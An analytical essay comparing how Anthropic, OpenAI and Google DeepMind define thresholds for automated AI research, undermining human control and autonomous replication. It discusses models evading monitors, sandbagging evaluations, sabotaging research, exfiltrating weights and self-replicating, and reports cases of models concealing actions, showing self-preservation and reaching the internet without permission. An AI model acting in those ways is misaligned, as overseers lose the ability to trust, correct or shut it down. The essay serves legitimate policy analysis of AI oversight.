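Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy, which is archived as ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model crossed the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling". Anthropic reasoned that such abilities could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It also thought they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

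Version 2.1, released in March 2025, split this threshold into two levels to clarify which capabilities would require safeguards beyond the tier Anthropic was then preparing. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration, defined by the 1,000x-a-year rate described above.

The 2.1 test for acceleration was quite different from the current one. It compared one year's growth in effective training compute for the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, with the average for 2018 to 2024. It didn't require the growth to have any particular cause, so a sudden worldwide rush to buy chips could have met the numerical threshold without AI doing any research. Anthropic also had a much earlier checkpoint, which ruled out both levels for any model that couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to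 eight hours. The current policy has no equivalent.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its entry-level researcher threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced that threshold with one that applied when a model could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

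Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite as a whole is that one developer can't keep the world safe by pausing alone, not that its models were about to reach the old threshold. Part of the lower level also remains. In a 2025 changelog entry, Anthropic had explained that the threat behind AI R&D-4 was mainly AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, and version 3.0 introduced a separate threshold for that. Still, the threshold for automated research rose considerably, from replacing one junior employee to doubling the speed of the field.

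Version 3.1 followed in April, after readers pointed out that the new phrase "compress two years into one" was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress and added the footnote with the 9x and 81x figures. It also introduced the substitution test, required that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling, and changed the baseline from the 2018 to 2024 rate of progress to the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. On its website, Anthropic describes the update as not significantly changing the substance, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes".

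The new baseline created a problem, which Anthropic fixed in version 3.4 in July. Suppose a lab has always progressed at 9x a year. Then good ideas become harder to find and chips harder to buy, and without AI its progress would fall to 3x a year, but its models do enough of the research to keep it at 9x. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the lab makes two years' worth of progress at the 3x rate in one year, so automation has doubled its speed. Under the April wording, the lab would arguably have crossed the threshold, even though its observed rate of progress had not changed.

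Under the July wording, the lab hasn't crossed the threshold. It must now also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant AI help, which means reaching 81x. Anthropic reasons that if AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same pace instead of speeding up. Anthropic also tightened the last condition. In April it was enough that continuing the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, and now this has to seem likely. Anthropic aims to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has proven difficult to turn into a test.

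The July change makes sense given that aim, since a lab that runs at a constant speed isn't in a runaway loop, but there are two reasons to be uneasy about it. First, if the chip shortage in the example ended, the lab could jump from 9x toward 81x within months, and the threshold would be triggered with little warning unless Anthropic had already declared that it expected the jump. Second, the lab depends on its models as heavily as one that is visibly accelerating, and the models have as much opportunity to tamper with its research. Anthropic has to rely on its misalignment threshold or the substitution test to catch that danger.

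### Does OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

In May 2026, the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical level is triggered too late, that its terms can't be measured, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it. The post briefly objected that the leading indicator would leave little time to act, since a model would already have to be better than the best human researchers. It mainly criticized the lagging indicator, which it estimated would let about three years of progress accumulate before OpenAI had to stop.

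That estimate doesn't quite follow from the post's own assumptions. It assumes that "several months" means six, and that progress jumps straight from normal speed to five times normal speed and stays there. Six months at that speed gives 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. The estimate also depends a lot on the word "several", since three months would give only 15 months of progress.

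On the other hand, assuming a sudden jump is generous to OpenAI. If the speed climbed steadily from normal to fivefold over two months, the climb would add six months of progress, for a total of three years. If it took six months, the total would be four years. Three years is therefore a reasonable figure, but only if the calculation includes a gradual climb, which the post leaves out.

The post doesn't mention a worse case, in which a company runs at four times the 2024 speed indefinitely and never triggers the lagging indicator. On the 9x baseline, that is more than 6,000x a year, far above the rate at which Anthropic would consider its speed test passed. Unless the company also had a superhuman research agent, its models could stay at High the whole time.

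The post contrasts OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's threshold, which uses a factor of two. The difference is partly about timing. If Anthropic waited to observe a full year at double speed, two years' worth of progress would accumulate first, not much less than the two and a half years under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's threshold is earlier largely because Anthropic can act on what it expects, which depends on its willingness to declare a crossing based on a forecast.

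Some of the post's complaints about measurement apply to Anthropic more than to OpenAI. The post suggests that even a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error, because Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress has roughly threefold uncertainty. A fivefold acceleration in that one trend would stand out, but a doubling might not. At the two ends of Epoch's range, efficiency grows by 1.8x or 6.3x a year, not the 3x in Anthropic's example. If computing power still grows 3x, a year of 81x combined growth could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.6 times the normal speed. A threshold low enough to give early warning is also low enough for ordinary noise to hide a real acceleration or look like one. Anthropic's requirement of at least three model generations for the historical rate helps a little by averaging out lucky streaks, but neither company defines a generation.

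The post makes a stronger case about who decides. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Several outside groups, including government institutes, tested the model in biology and cybersecurity. There's no obvious reason outsiders can't examine AI research too. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, but kept the right to redact what METR published.

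Under the post's proposed limit on task length, OpenAI would halt when its models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person two months. The author chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long to produce a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The author concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance. The limit is easier to check than a "generational" improvement, but it brings back the problem from the previous section, because a model could complete two-month tasks while the shortage of chips held overall progress at its normal rate. A lab would still need a separate measure of the speed of progress.

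No one defended OpenAI in the replies to the post, and one reader argued for stopping AI development right now, partly because each new model makes a later pause harder. The author agreed that this would be ideal but thought people are more likely to accept a future red line than one that applies today.

A defense of the Critical threshold would probably start from the High level, which OpenAI describes as the milestone by which it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical will require. On this reading, the warning comes at High, before a model reaches Critical. This answers part of the complaint about lateness, but it leaves a very wide gap between the two levels, from a helpful assistant for each researcher to nearly fivefold progress. OpenAI has no intermediate level for, say, a doubling. Its planned rewrite of the framework would be a natural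 place to add one.

### A rate of progress is an outcome but not a harm

The speed tests are in one sense closer to harm thresholds than the ability tests are. A doubling of the pace of AI progress is a change in the world that affects everyone, while a score on a research task only describes the model. But the effects of that change can be good or bad, since faster progress could bring better medicines, better cyberattacks, or both.

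Anthropic's threshold comes closest to including harm in its definition. It covers only fields where fast progress "could cause threats to international security" or sudden shifts in the balance of power. But these harms only determine which fields are included. Once AI research is included, a model can cross the threshold without anyone showing that such a threat exists.

METR, an outside reviewer, examined the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on automated research and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is a speed rather than a level of harm.

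Faster AI progress mainly reduces the time available for safety testing. OpenAI puts a model generation at about 20 weeks in 2024 and four weeks at the Critical level. If a safety team needs six weeks to test each generation properly, it has 14 weeks to spare at the 2024 pace. At the Critical pace, the next generation arrives before testing is finished, and the backlog grows by two weeks with each generation. This is roughly OpenAI's worry when it refers to oversight practices becoming insufficient. But if AI also makes testing five times as fast, and the results are still trustworthy, the team needs little more than a week and keeps up easily. Two companies could therefore progress at the same rate while only one releases models that nobody has finished checking.

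## Thresholds for undermining human control

A company controls a model if its staff can see what the model does, correct it and shut it down. A model undermines that control if, for example, it hides its actions from a monitoring system, falsifies its test results or plants a weakness in the software that confines it. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns a model's ability to get around oversight. Anthropic's also depends on where a company uses the model, and OpenAI grades models by their skill at both ordinary work and evasion.

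### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Instrumental reasoning means working out which intermediate steps serve a goal. If someone asks an AI agent to speed up a slow program, the agent might reason that it should first measure which part is slow. People want agents to do this, but the same ability could lead an agent to conclude that it would finish sooner by disabling the software that reviews its commands.

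Google was concerned that this kind of reasoning could give a model two abilities. Situational awareness means working out and using relevant details of the setting the model runs in, such as who reads its logs. Stealth means getting around basic oversight mechanisms, for example by doing the forbidden part of a job on a machine that keeps no logs. Situational awareness poses little threat without stealth, because a model that knows about the logs still can't avoid them.

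Google DeepMind introduced two instrumental reasoning levels in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, and kept them in version 3.0 that September. A model reached Level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reached Level 2 if the company couldn't detect or rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its scratchpads. For Level 1, Google DeepMind suggested using software to monitor the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) in high-stakes uses inside the company, but it had not yet suggested a mitigation for Level 2.

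In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind called these levels "illustrative only", recommended no security measures for them and left misalignment off its list of risk domains. Nor did it set them any risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which a company considers a model's risk low enough to go ahead. A model could therefore have reached Level 1 without affecting any decision that the framework required.

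### The Stealth and Situational Awareness level

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with AI research and replaced the two levels with one, the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. The company kept Level 1's definition almost word for word but attached requirements to it. When a model reaches the level, the company periodically assesses the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. It must find that risk acceptable before releasing the model externally or deploying it internally for high-risk uses, which include building security infrastructure and automating AI research.

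A model passes this assessment if Google DeepMind judges either that safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause such harm. Google DeepMind must also consider the model's security adequate. The requirement is weaker than the one for a Critical Capability Level because the company doesn't have to write a safety case. It also doesn't apply to further development, so Google DeepMind can continue training a model at this level before the model passes.

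The level is more binding than its predecessor but ranks lower, because the instrumental reasoning levels in version 3.0 were Critical Capability Levels. The wording of the threshold hardly changed, so Google DeepMind reclassified the same event, a model significantly undermining human control, from severe harm to harm that is "significant but not severe". Neither version describes the harm.

There is a reasonable case for the lower rank. Google DeepMind describes the level as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin to arise, and expects those risks to become severe at its higher levels for AI research. A model that can evade a basic monitor but isn't good at much else might ruin a research project, but probably couldn't do anything worse. However, the definition sets no limit on the harm. If a model of modest research ability secretly switched off the filters that stop users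 from getting help with biological weapons, it would undermine human control, and the harm could be severe.

Level 2 has no direct successor, so Google DeepMind no longer has a named level for the point at which chain-of-thought monitoring, the safeguard it proposed in 2025, stops working. A model that evades this monitoring now reaches the same level as one that evades only basic checks, unless it is also good enough at AI research to reach a Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind may still notice the difference, since it can consider in its assessment whether the model could get around the safeguards.

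### What "cannot rule out" requires

Unlike most thresholds, this one depends on what Google DeepMind knows about a model as well as on the model itself. A model crosses it if there is doubt about its safety, so the company has to show that the model is safe. This rule is cautious, but it means that a model could cross the threshold because the company's tests are poor and drop back below it when the tests improve, with no change in the model.

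The clause has no standard for ruling something out. If evaluators think there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model could undermine control, they haven't ruled it out. At 1 in 10,000, some people would say they had, and others would want more evidence, particularly if thousands of copies of the model were running. OpenAI has a similar rule of caution. Its Frontier Governance Framework reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. OpenAI applies this caution to a threshold that describes the model's abilities, whereas Google DeepMind makes the doubt part of the threshold itself.

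"Human control" could mean several things. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop deleting files has escaped control over one task. An agent that alters its successor's training data may weaken the company's control over every later model. Google DeepMind relies on the word "significantly" to separate these cases but gives no examples of what is significant.

The phrase "absent additional mitigations" excludes extra safeguards but not ordinary ones, so the threshold depends on which oversight counts as basic. If software that reads a model's reasoning became standard across the company, a model might have to be much stealthier to reach the level. That would be fair because oversight would have improved, but two models that reached the level a year apart might then have very different abilities.

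### Anthropic's high-stakes settings

Until February 2026, Anthropic required a case about misalignment once a model reached its AI research threshold, meaning it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then had to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. But a model can sabotage research without being able to replace a researcher. Anthropic (2025) had already published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it considered below the threshold.

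Anthropic replaced this requirement with a row that lists reliance on the AI systems, access to sensitive assets, and a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. The row also has a harm clause, under which it must be plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

Reliance and access depend on the company that uses the model. Suppose two companies use identical copies of a model. One lets it maintain the code that trains the next model and rarely checks its changes. The other uses it to sort customer emails and gives it access to nothing else. The first company is probably above the threshold and the second isn't.

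Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a similar real case, a variant of one of its Claude models trained to refuse fewer requests so that it could be used to test dangerous capabilities. The variant showed modestly more deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage than the ordinary model, though all three stayed within the very low range of other recent models. But Anthropic generally doesn't use the variant in its coding agent or give it comparable opportunities for sabotage. As the row is worded, the variant could therefore fall below the threshold while the better-behaved ordinary model is above it. This makes sense if the purpose is to find where sabotage could do the most damage.

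A weakness of this approach is that a developer can't see every setting where its model is used. Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how others use Claude Opus 4.6 than about its own use, though it expected major governments and other AI developers to use the model substantially. Someone at a ministry could give the model a role that meets the threshold without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The problem is less urgent because Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and only later in government and other high-stakes settings, but it will grow as more organizations rely on AI.

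The threshold concerns what the AI systems could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", not what they tend to do, so the evaluator has to assume that the goal is there. Whether a model has such a goal matters later, when the developer argues that sabotage won't happen.

### A catastrophe measured in odds

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on harm, although the sabotage itself doesn't have to hurt anyone. Anthropic generally uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems.

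The February report contains an example of how large an increase would matter, which is a proportional rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. If the chance of the catastrophe without sabotage is $p$, the proportional increase is $r$, and the chance that a model successfully carries out the sabotage is $s$, then the model adds

$$s \times r \times p$$

to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose $p$ is 4%. Successful sabotage that raises it by half brings it to 6%. If the chance of successful sabotage is 1 in 1,000, the model adds 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 1 in 50,000. If $p$ were 20% instead, the same sabotage would add 1 in 10,000. (These percentages are invented.) So the same increase of 50% is five times as harmful in a world that is already in five times as much danger. Nobody can measure $p$, so the clause provides a sense of scale more than a test.

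Anthropic's other threat models describe the catastrophes that sabotage might make more likely. In February, the company pointed to automated research, where its concerns include lasting shifts in the global balance of power and humanity losing control over civilization. Sabotage that raised the odds of these scenarios by half would carry about half their expected harm. Oddly, the harm in the misalignment threshold comes largely from automated research, whose own threshold doesn't require any harm.

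The word "irreversibly" narrows the clause considerably. If a model plants a weakness in the company's software and an engineer removes it the next morning, the odds of a later catastrophe may return to their earlier level. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. One exception would be a model sending its own weights to a criminal group, which the company might notice immediately but be unable to undo.

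It isn't clear how much the harm clause affects whether a model crosses the threshold. It could be a separate test that requires evaluators to show that catastrophic sabotage is plausible, or it could explain why reliance, access and capacity matter. When Anthropic concluded in February that some of its models met the threshold, it quoted the wording on those three elements but not the harm clause or the mention of subterfuge. It then argued that its models wouldn't carry out catastrophic sabotage. This suggests that Anthropic used the harm clause mainly to decide what it had to argue.

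Earlier the same month, Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed below Anthropic's old AI research threshold. The new wording, not a new model, led to Anthropic's finding and made a misalignment case necessary.

It is also somewhat unclear which behavior counts. In February, Anthropic included possible innocent mistakes by models in particularly high-stakes situations. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He disagrees with this exclusion because much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was incidental harm, including damage to a training pipeline. If an agent carelessly corrupts the data for the next model's safety training, that model is no safer than if the agent had done it on purpose.

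### OpenAI's research categories and loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the same danger in two Research Categories, Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards. Sandbagging is a model's ability and propensity to behave in significantly different ways on evaluations than in real conditions, making the evaluations invalid. Undermining Safeguards is a model's ability and propensity to act against the safeguards placed on it, for instance by colluding with the models that oversee it or planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code.

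Both definitions combine what a model can do with what it tends to do. Including tendencies makes particular sense for sandbagging, because almost any capable model could get a test question wrong on purpose if told to, but test results become unreliable when it does so without being told.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control. They grade two qualities together, skill at work and skill at evasion:

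| Tier | Skill at work | Skill at evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of expert humans | Basic situational awareness when testers draw it out, and deception in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
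| 3 | Outperforms top human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | So stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it has evaded control |

Tier 3 and the second part of Tier 2 resemble Google DeepMind's abandoned Level 2, since all three concern models that get past monitoring of their reasoning. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. It published them about a month after Google DeepMind turned its own exploratory text into a rule.

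These tiers don't include propensity. OpenAI's examples include a model that underperforms subtly "when instructed" and one that exploits gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". A model can therefore reach Tier 2 without ever having deceived anyone on its own initiative. This is a big difference from the Research Categories, and it makes the tiers easier to test, because evaluators can ask for the behavior. But a model that often tries to deceive people but does it badly would stay in a low tier.

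OpenAI also doesn't explain how to classify a model that meets only the evasion half of Tier 2, such as one that hides its actions very well but writes code like a mediocre junior engineer. Putting such a model in Tier 1 would probably be a mistake if it had access to the company's monitoring system, because breaking that system would take less skill than building it.

The tiers don't take damage into account, not even the document's general minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model's tier would be the same whether the worst it could plausibly do was spoil a software project or help start a war. OpenAI does, however, estimate the severity and probability of harm from loss of control as part of its risk analysis.

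### Ability, tendency and setting compared

Each company considers ability, tendency and setting at some stage, but they do so at different points.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Part of the threshold | Part of the threshold | Part of the threshold |
| Tendency | Considered after a crossing | Considered after a crossing | Left out, but part of the Research Categories |
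| Setting | Partly in the threshold, through "basic oversight", and considered again for high-risk internal use | Part of the threshold, through reliance and access | Considered when OpenAI chooses safeguards |

Suppose a company uses a model only to sort customer emails. The model can slip commands past a monitor but has never done so without being told to, and it is a little worse than an expert at writing code. Its ability could put it at Google DeepMind's level, though it might then pass the assessment because of its harmless record. It wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold, because nobody relies on it for anything sensitive. It would fall somewhere between OpenAI's first two tiers. If the company then put the model in charge of its training code, only the model's classification under Anthropic's framework would have to change, although Google DeepMind would have to assess the new use before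 allowing it.

All three companies seem right to leave tendency out of the threshold. A model's tendencies can change with a new round of training or an unusual prompt, whereas its abilities change relatively slowly, and evaluators can look for them by instructing the model to behave as badly as it can. A company that treated a model as safe because it had behaved well so far might not have safeguards ready when that changed.

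### What would count as evidence

Evidence about the setting is the easiest to get, because a company can look up which systems a model can access and how much of its work people review. In February, Anthropic listed conditions under which its argument might no longer cover a new model, and several concerned the setting. One was that a model worked where it could carry out one of the sabotage scenarios and fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behavior. Another was that a model did nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security function and no human expert routinely reviewed that work in enough depth to spot serious problems.

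Evaluations can provide evidence about whether a model can evade oversight, but its tendency to do so is harder to assess because even rare attempts matter. If a model makes no attempt at sabotage in 1,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For a model handling 100,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean about 300 attempts daily. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

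Anthropic's August report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs and should show up in testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. thezvi objects that the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. This would make context-dependent misalignment at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind, since the model would behave well whenever the company was testing it.

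Evidence about a model's tendencies therefore depends on evidence about its abilities, because good behavior is much less reassuring if the model could have hidden bad behavior. Anthropic's August argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true over time.

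This is a particular problem for Google DeepMind's second way of passing its assessment. A model reaches the level because the company can't rule out that it would get around basic oversight. The company may then accept the risk because the model seems very unlikely to have the necessary propensities, but some of the evidence for this may come from that same oversight. Stronger oversight, or evidence about how the company trained the model, could help. Google DeepMind doesn't specify which evidence it would accept.

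Finding bad tendencies in a model doesn't settle how much risk it poses either. In an April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model than Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had shown a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had also actively concealed their actions. Anthropic judged that this didn't imply a significantly higher risk of significantly harmful actions, and rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The threshold couldn't reflect this change, because some of Anthropic's models had already met it in February.

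In the August report, Anthropic breaks the risk from each type of misalignment into three factors:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it occurs}) \times (\text{expected harm if it occurs}) \times (\text{fraction of harm not prevented})$$

thezvi accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone could measure the factors. The last one depends on the company noticing in time, and he doubts that Anthropic would. By his account, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and check.

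## Why autonomous replication stopped being a threshold of its own

Developers can in principle shut down a model that falsifies tests or hides from a monitor, because it is still running on their computers. A model that obtained money, rented servers and ran copies of itself on them would be much harder to stop. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Adaptation means coping with obstacles, such as finding a new server company after the old one closes the account.

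In August 2024, all three frameworks covered autonomous replication and adaptation. METR's comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), listed it as a shared threat model, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. By April 2025, all three companies had demoted or removed it.

### How replication would work

The model's weights first have to get out of the company, either because the model copies them out or because someone steals them. The copy then needs money, hardware powerful enough to run it, and software that lets it act on its own. It also has to set up more copies before someone shuts it down.

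Whether the copies spread depends on two quantities. If a copy takes $g$ days on average to set up another one, and survives $L$ days before someone shuts it down, it produces about

$$R = L / g$$

new copies in its lifetime. Suppose a copy sets up another every 10 days and survives for 20. Then $R$ is 2, and the population doubles with each generation. If server companies learn to spot the copies and close them down within 5 days, $R$ falls to 0.5, and a thousand copies become 500, then 250, and soon none. (The numbers are invented.) The model is equally capable in both cases, so a test of the model alone can't settle whether it could keep itself going.

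### Anthropic's threshold and checkpoint

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic named two general sources of catastrophic risk: misuse, and autonomy and replication. It set a threshold for "autonomous replication in the lab", which a model would reach by passing at least half of a set of tasks. The five sample tasks included writing a simple worm that spreads to almost undefended machines, hiding a backdoor in an open model, and adding a feature to a web programming tool. Each was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours.

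A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic made this test lenient on purpose, because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try at all five tasks would pass each task with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It would pass at least three of the five, and so reach the threshold, about 77% of the time.

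Real replication requires a model to get many steps right in a row. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 10% of the time gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts. Anthropic itself thought a model at the threshold was unlikely to persist in the real world, or to get past even simple security meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. It left real-world replication to a higher level, which it sketched as covering a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. In the formula, $R$ would be at least 1 in ordinary conditions and below 1 once people made that effort.

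If a model had crossed the 2023 threshold, Anthropic would still have had to pause training until its security was strong enough to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. It would also have needed stronger protections against misuse before deploying the model.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, a level that prompts more testing and preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. According to the changelog, Anthropic had originally wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better. It had since concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", didn't need the stronger safeguards.

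The checkpoint kept the two-to-eight-hour standard but applied it to a wide range of software tasks. Anthropic considered the ability to do such tasks a possible precursor to both replication and automated AI research. The same update gave automated AI research its own threshold. By then, Anthropic had replaced the five sample tasks, arguing that the new ones were a better test of the two-to-eight-hour standard.

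Anthropic's current policy has neither the threshold nor the checkpoint. Its threshold for misaligned AI still includes a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation, but a model could have that capacity without being able to pay for a server.

### OpenAI's split of Model Autonomy

OpenAI included replication in a category called Model Autonomy in December 2023. A model reached Medium if it could, for example, rent a server or complete a small freelance job, and High if it could do open-ended machine learning work that would be a significant step toward improving itself. It reached Critical if it could do any one of the following:

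- survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit, with minimal human instruction
- copy itself out of the company under the security then in place
- carry out AI research fully autonomously

OpenAI would not develop a model further if it was still at Critical after mitigations. But the High level didn't mention replication, so a model that was close to supporting itself could have stayed at Medium, where OpenAI allowed deployment. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the document but said the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high.

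In April 2025, OpenAI split Model Autonomy into three categories:

| Category | What the model can do | Harm in the definition | Status | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Self-improvement | Speed up AI research | None | Tracked | Strong security at High; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for a threat such as a cyberattack | Borrowed from the threat it carries out | Research | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
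| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes | The crimes must together cause severe harm | Research | Make it a tracked category |

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the update as adding a category for models that could self-replicate. The category was new, but the update moved self-replication down from the Critical level, where it had been included since 2023 and could stop development.

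Although Long-range Autonomy is a research category, it can add a requirement for safeguards against misalignment to a model that is already High in another category, such as biology. Without Long-range Autonomy, cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers those safeguards, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. Replication has no such effect on other categories. OpenAI plans to start tracking replication if it becomes a serious concern, which would first require writing the thresholds.

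### Google DeepMind's autonomy level

Google DeepMind had the most concrete definition. Version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, listed Autonomy as one of four risk domains. The domain had a single level, which a model reached if it could acquire resources and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google treated this as a misuse risk, in which someone uses the replicating model as a tool, and left misaligned AI to future work. It reasoned that such a model could do harm in many ways, that a shortage of resources wouldn't limit its activity, and that it might be especially hard to constrain if well-equipped people were using it.

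The level lasted less than nine months. Google removed the domain in version 2.0, in February 2025, explaining in a footnote that it thought its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its threat models suggested that it wouldn't need heightened safeguards when deploying such a model. They also suggested that modest protection against theft of the weights would be enough, roughly level two of five on a security scale from the research organization RAND.

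Google saw no need for extra deployment safeguards, such as misuse filters, against autonomous replication, unlike for the weapons and cyberattack thresholds it kept. The recommended security level doesn't explain much, because it was the same for all of these thresholds.

The misalignment section covered the risk only partly. Its two instrumental reasoning levels depended on stealth and situational awareness, with no mention of money, servers or copies. A model could rent hardware under its own name and openly run copies without reaching either level. When Google replaced them with its stealth level in version 3.1, it didn't bring back a level for replication.

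### An ability in search of a harm

For weapons, the companies began with a disaster and asked which abilities would bring it about. For replication, they began with the ability, which looked alarming in itself because a model that nobody can switch off is the classic picture of losing control of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI made it a trigger for strict measures before describing how the copies would hurt people, and Google gave only a general account. When the companies later looked for a path from replication to severe harm, they reached different conclusions. Anthropic judged that the level of ability it had chosen wasn't dangerous enough, and Google judged that ordinary measures dealt with the misuse risk. OpenAI judged that the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", which leaves open how dangerous replication is.

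OpenAI's framework is the most puzzling case. Of the three categories that replaced Model Autonomy, replication is the only one whose definition includes severe harm. Yet OpenAI doesn't track replication, though it does track self-improvement, whose definition includes no harm.

The harm clause may be part of the reason. OpenAI tracks a category only if it meets five criteria, including that evaluations can measure it. An evaluator can test whether a model can set up a server, pay for it and start a working copy. It is much harder to test whether the copies could commit crimes that add up to severe harm. If they ran scams that took $10,000 from each victim, they would need 20 million successful scams to cause $200 billion in losses, enough to count as severe harm. At ten successful scams a day each, 10,000 copies would need 200 days. An evaluator could try one scam on a volunteer, but no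 experiment on the model would show whether banks, police and server companies would leave 10,000 copies alone for that long.

If OpenAI removed the harm clause, the category would be much easier to measure, but it would also include a copy that covers its own costs by translating documents and does no harm. OpenAI accepts a similarly broad definition for self-improvement, and it could define replication the same way, as an ability that makes other dangers harder to stop.

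### The case against the demotion

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found it unsettling that Anthropic had downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint that did not commit the company to any particular action. The commenter also asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risk.

The complaint is fair about safeguards but too strong about process. Anthropic did promise to take steps at the checkpoint, including testing for the full AI research threshold, specifying the safeguards for it in more detail and reconsidering its list of thresholds. But it now only "aimed" to have the stronger security in place or nearly in place by then. The reader also thought Anthropic hadn't explained the change. The changelog does give a reason, but not the analysis behind it.

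A deeper objection is that requiring a mature threat model tends to exclude the most general dangers. Google originally worried that a replicating model could do harm in many ways that would be difficult to predict. If so, nobody will be able to describe one well-understood path to disaster, and a company that waits for one may not act until copies are already running. Replication also removes the usual remedy for mistakes. A company that underestimates its model's skill in biology can add filters or withdraw the model, but it can't withdraw copies running on other people's servers.

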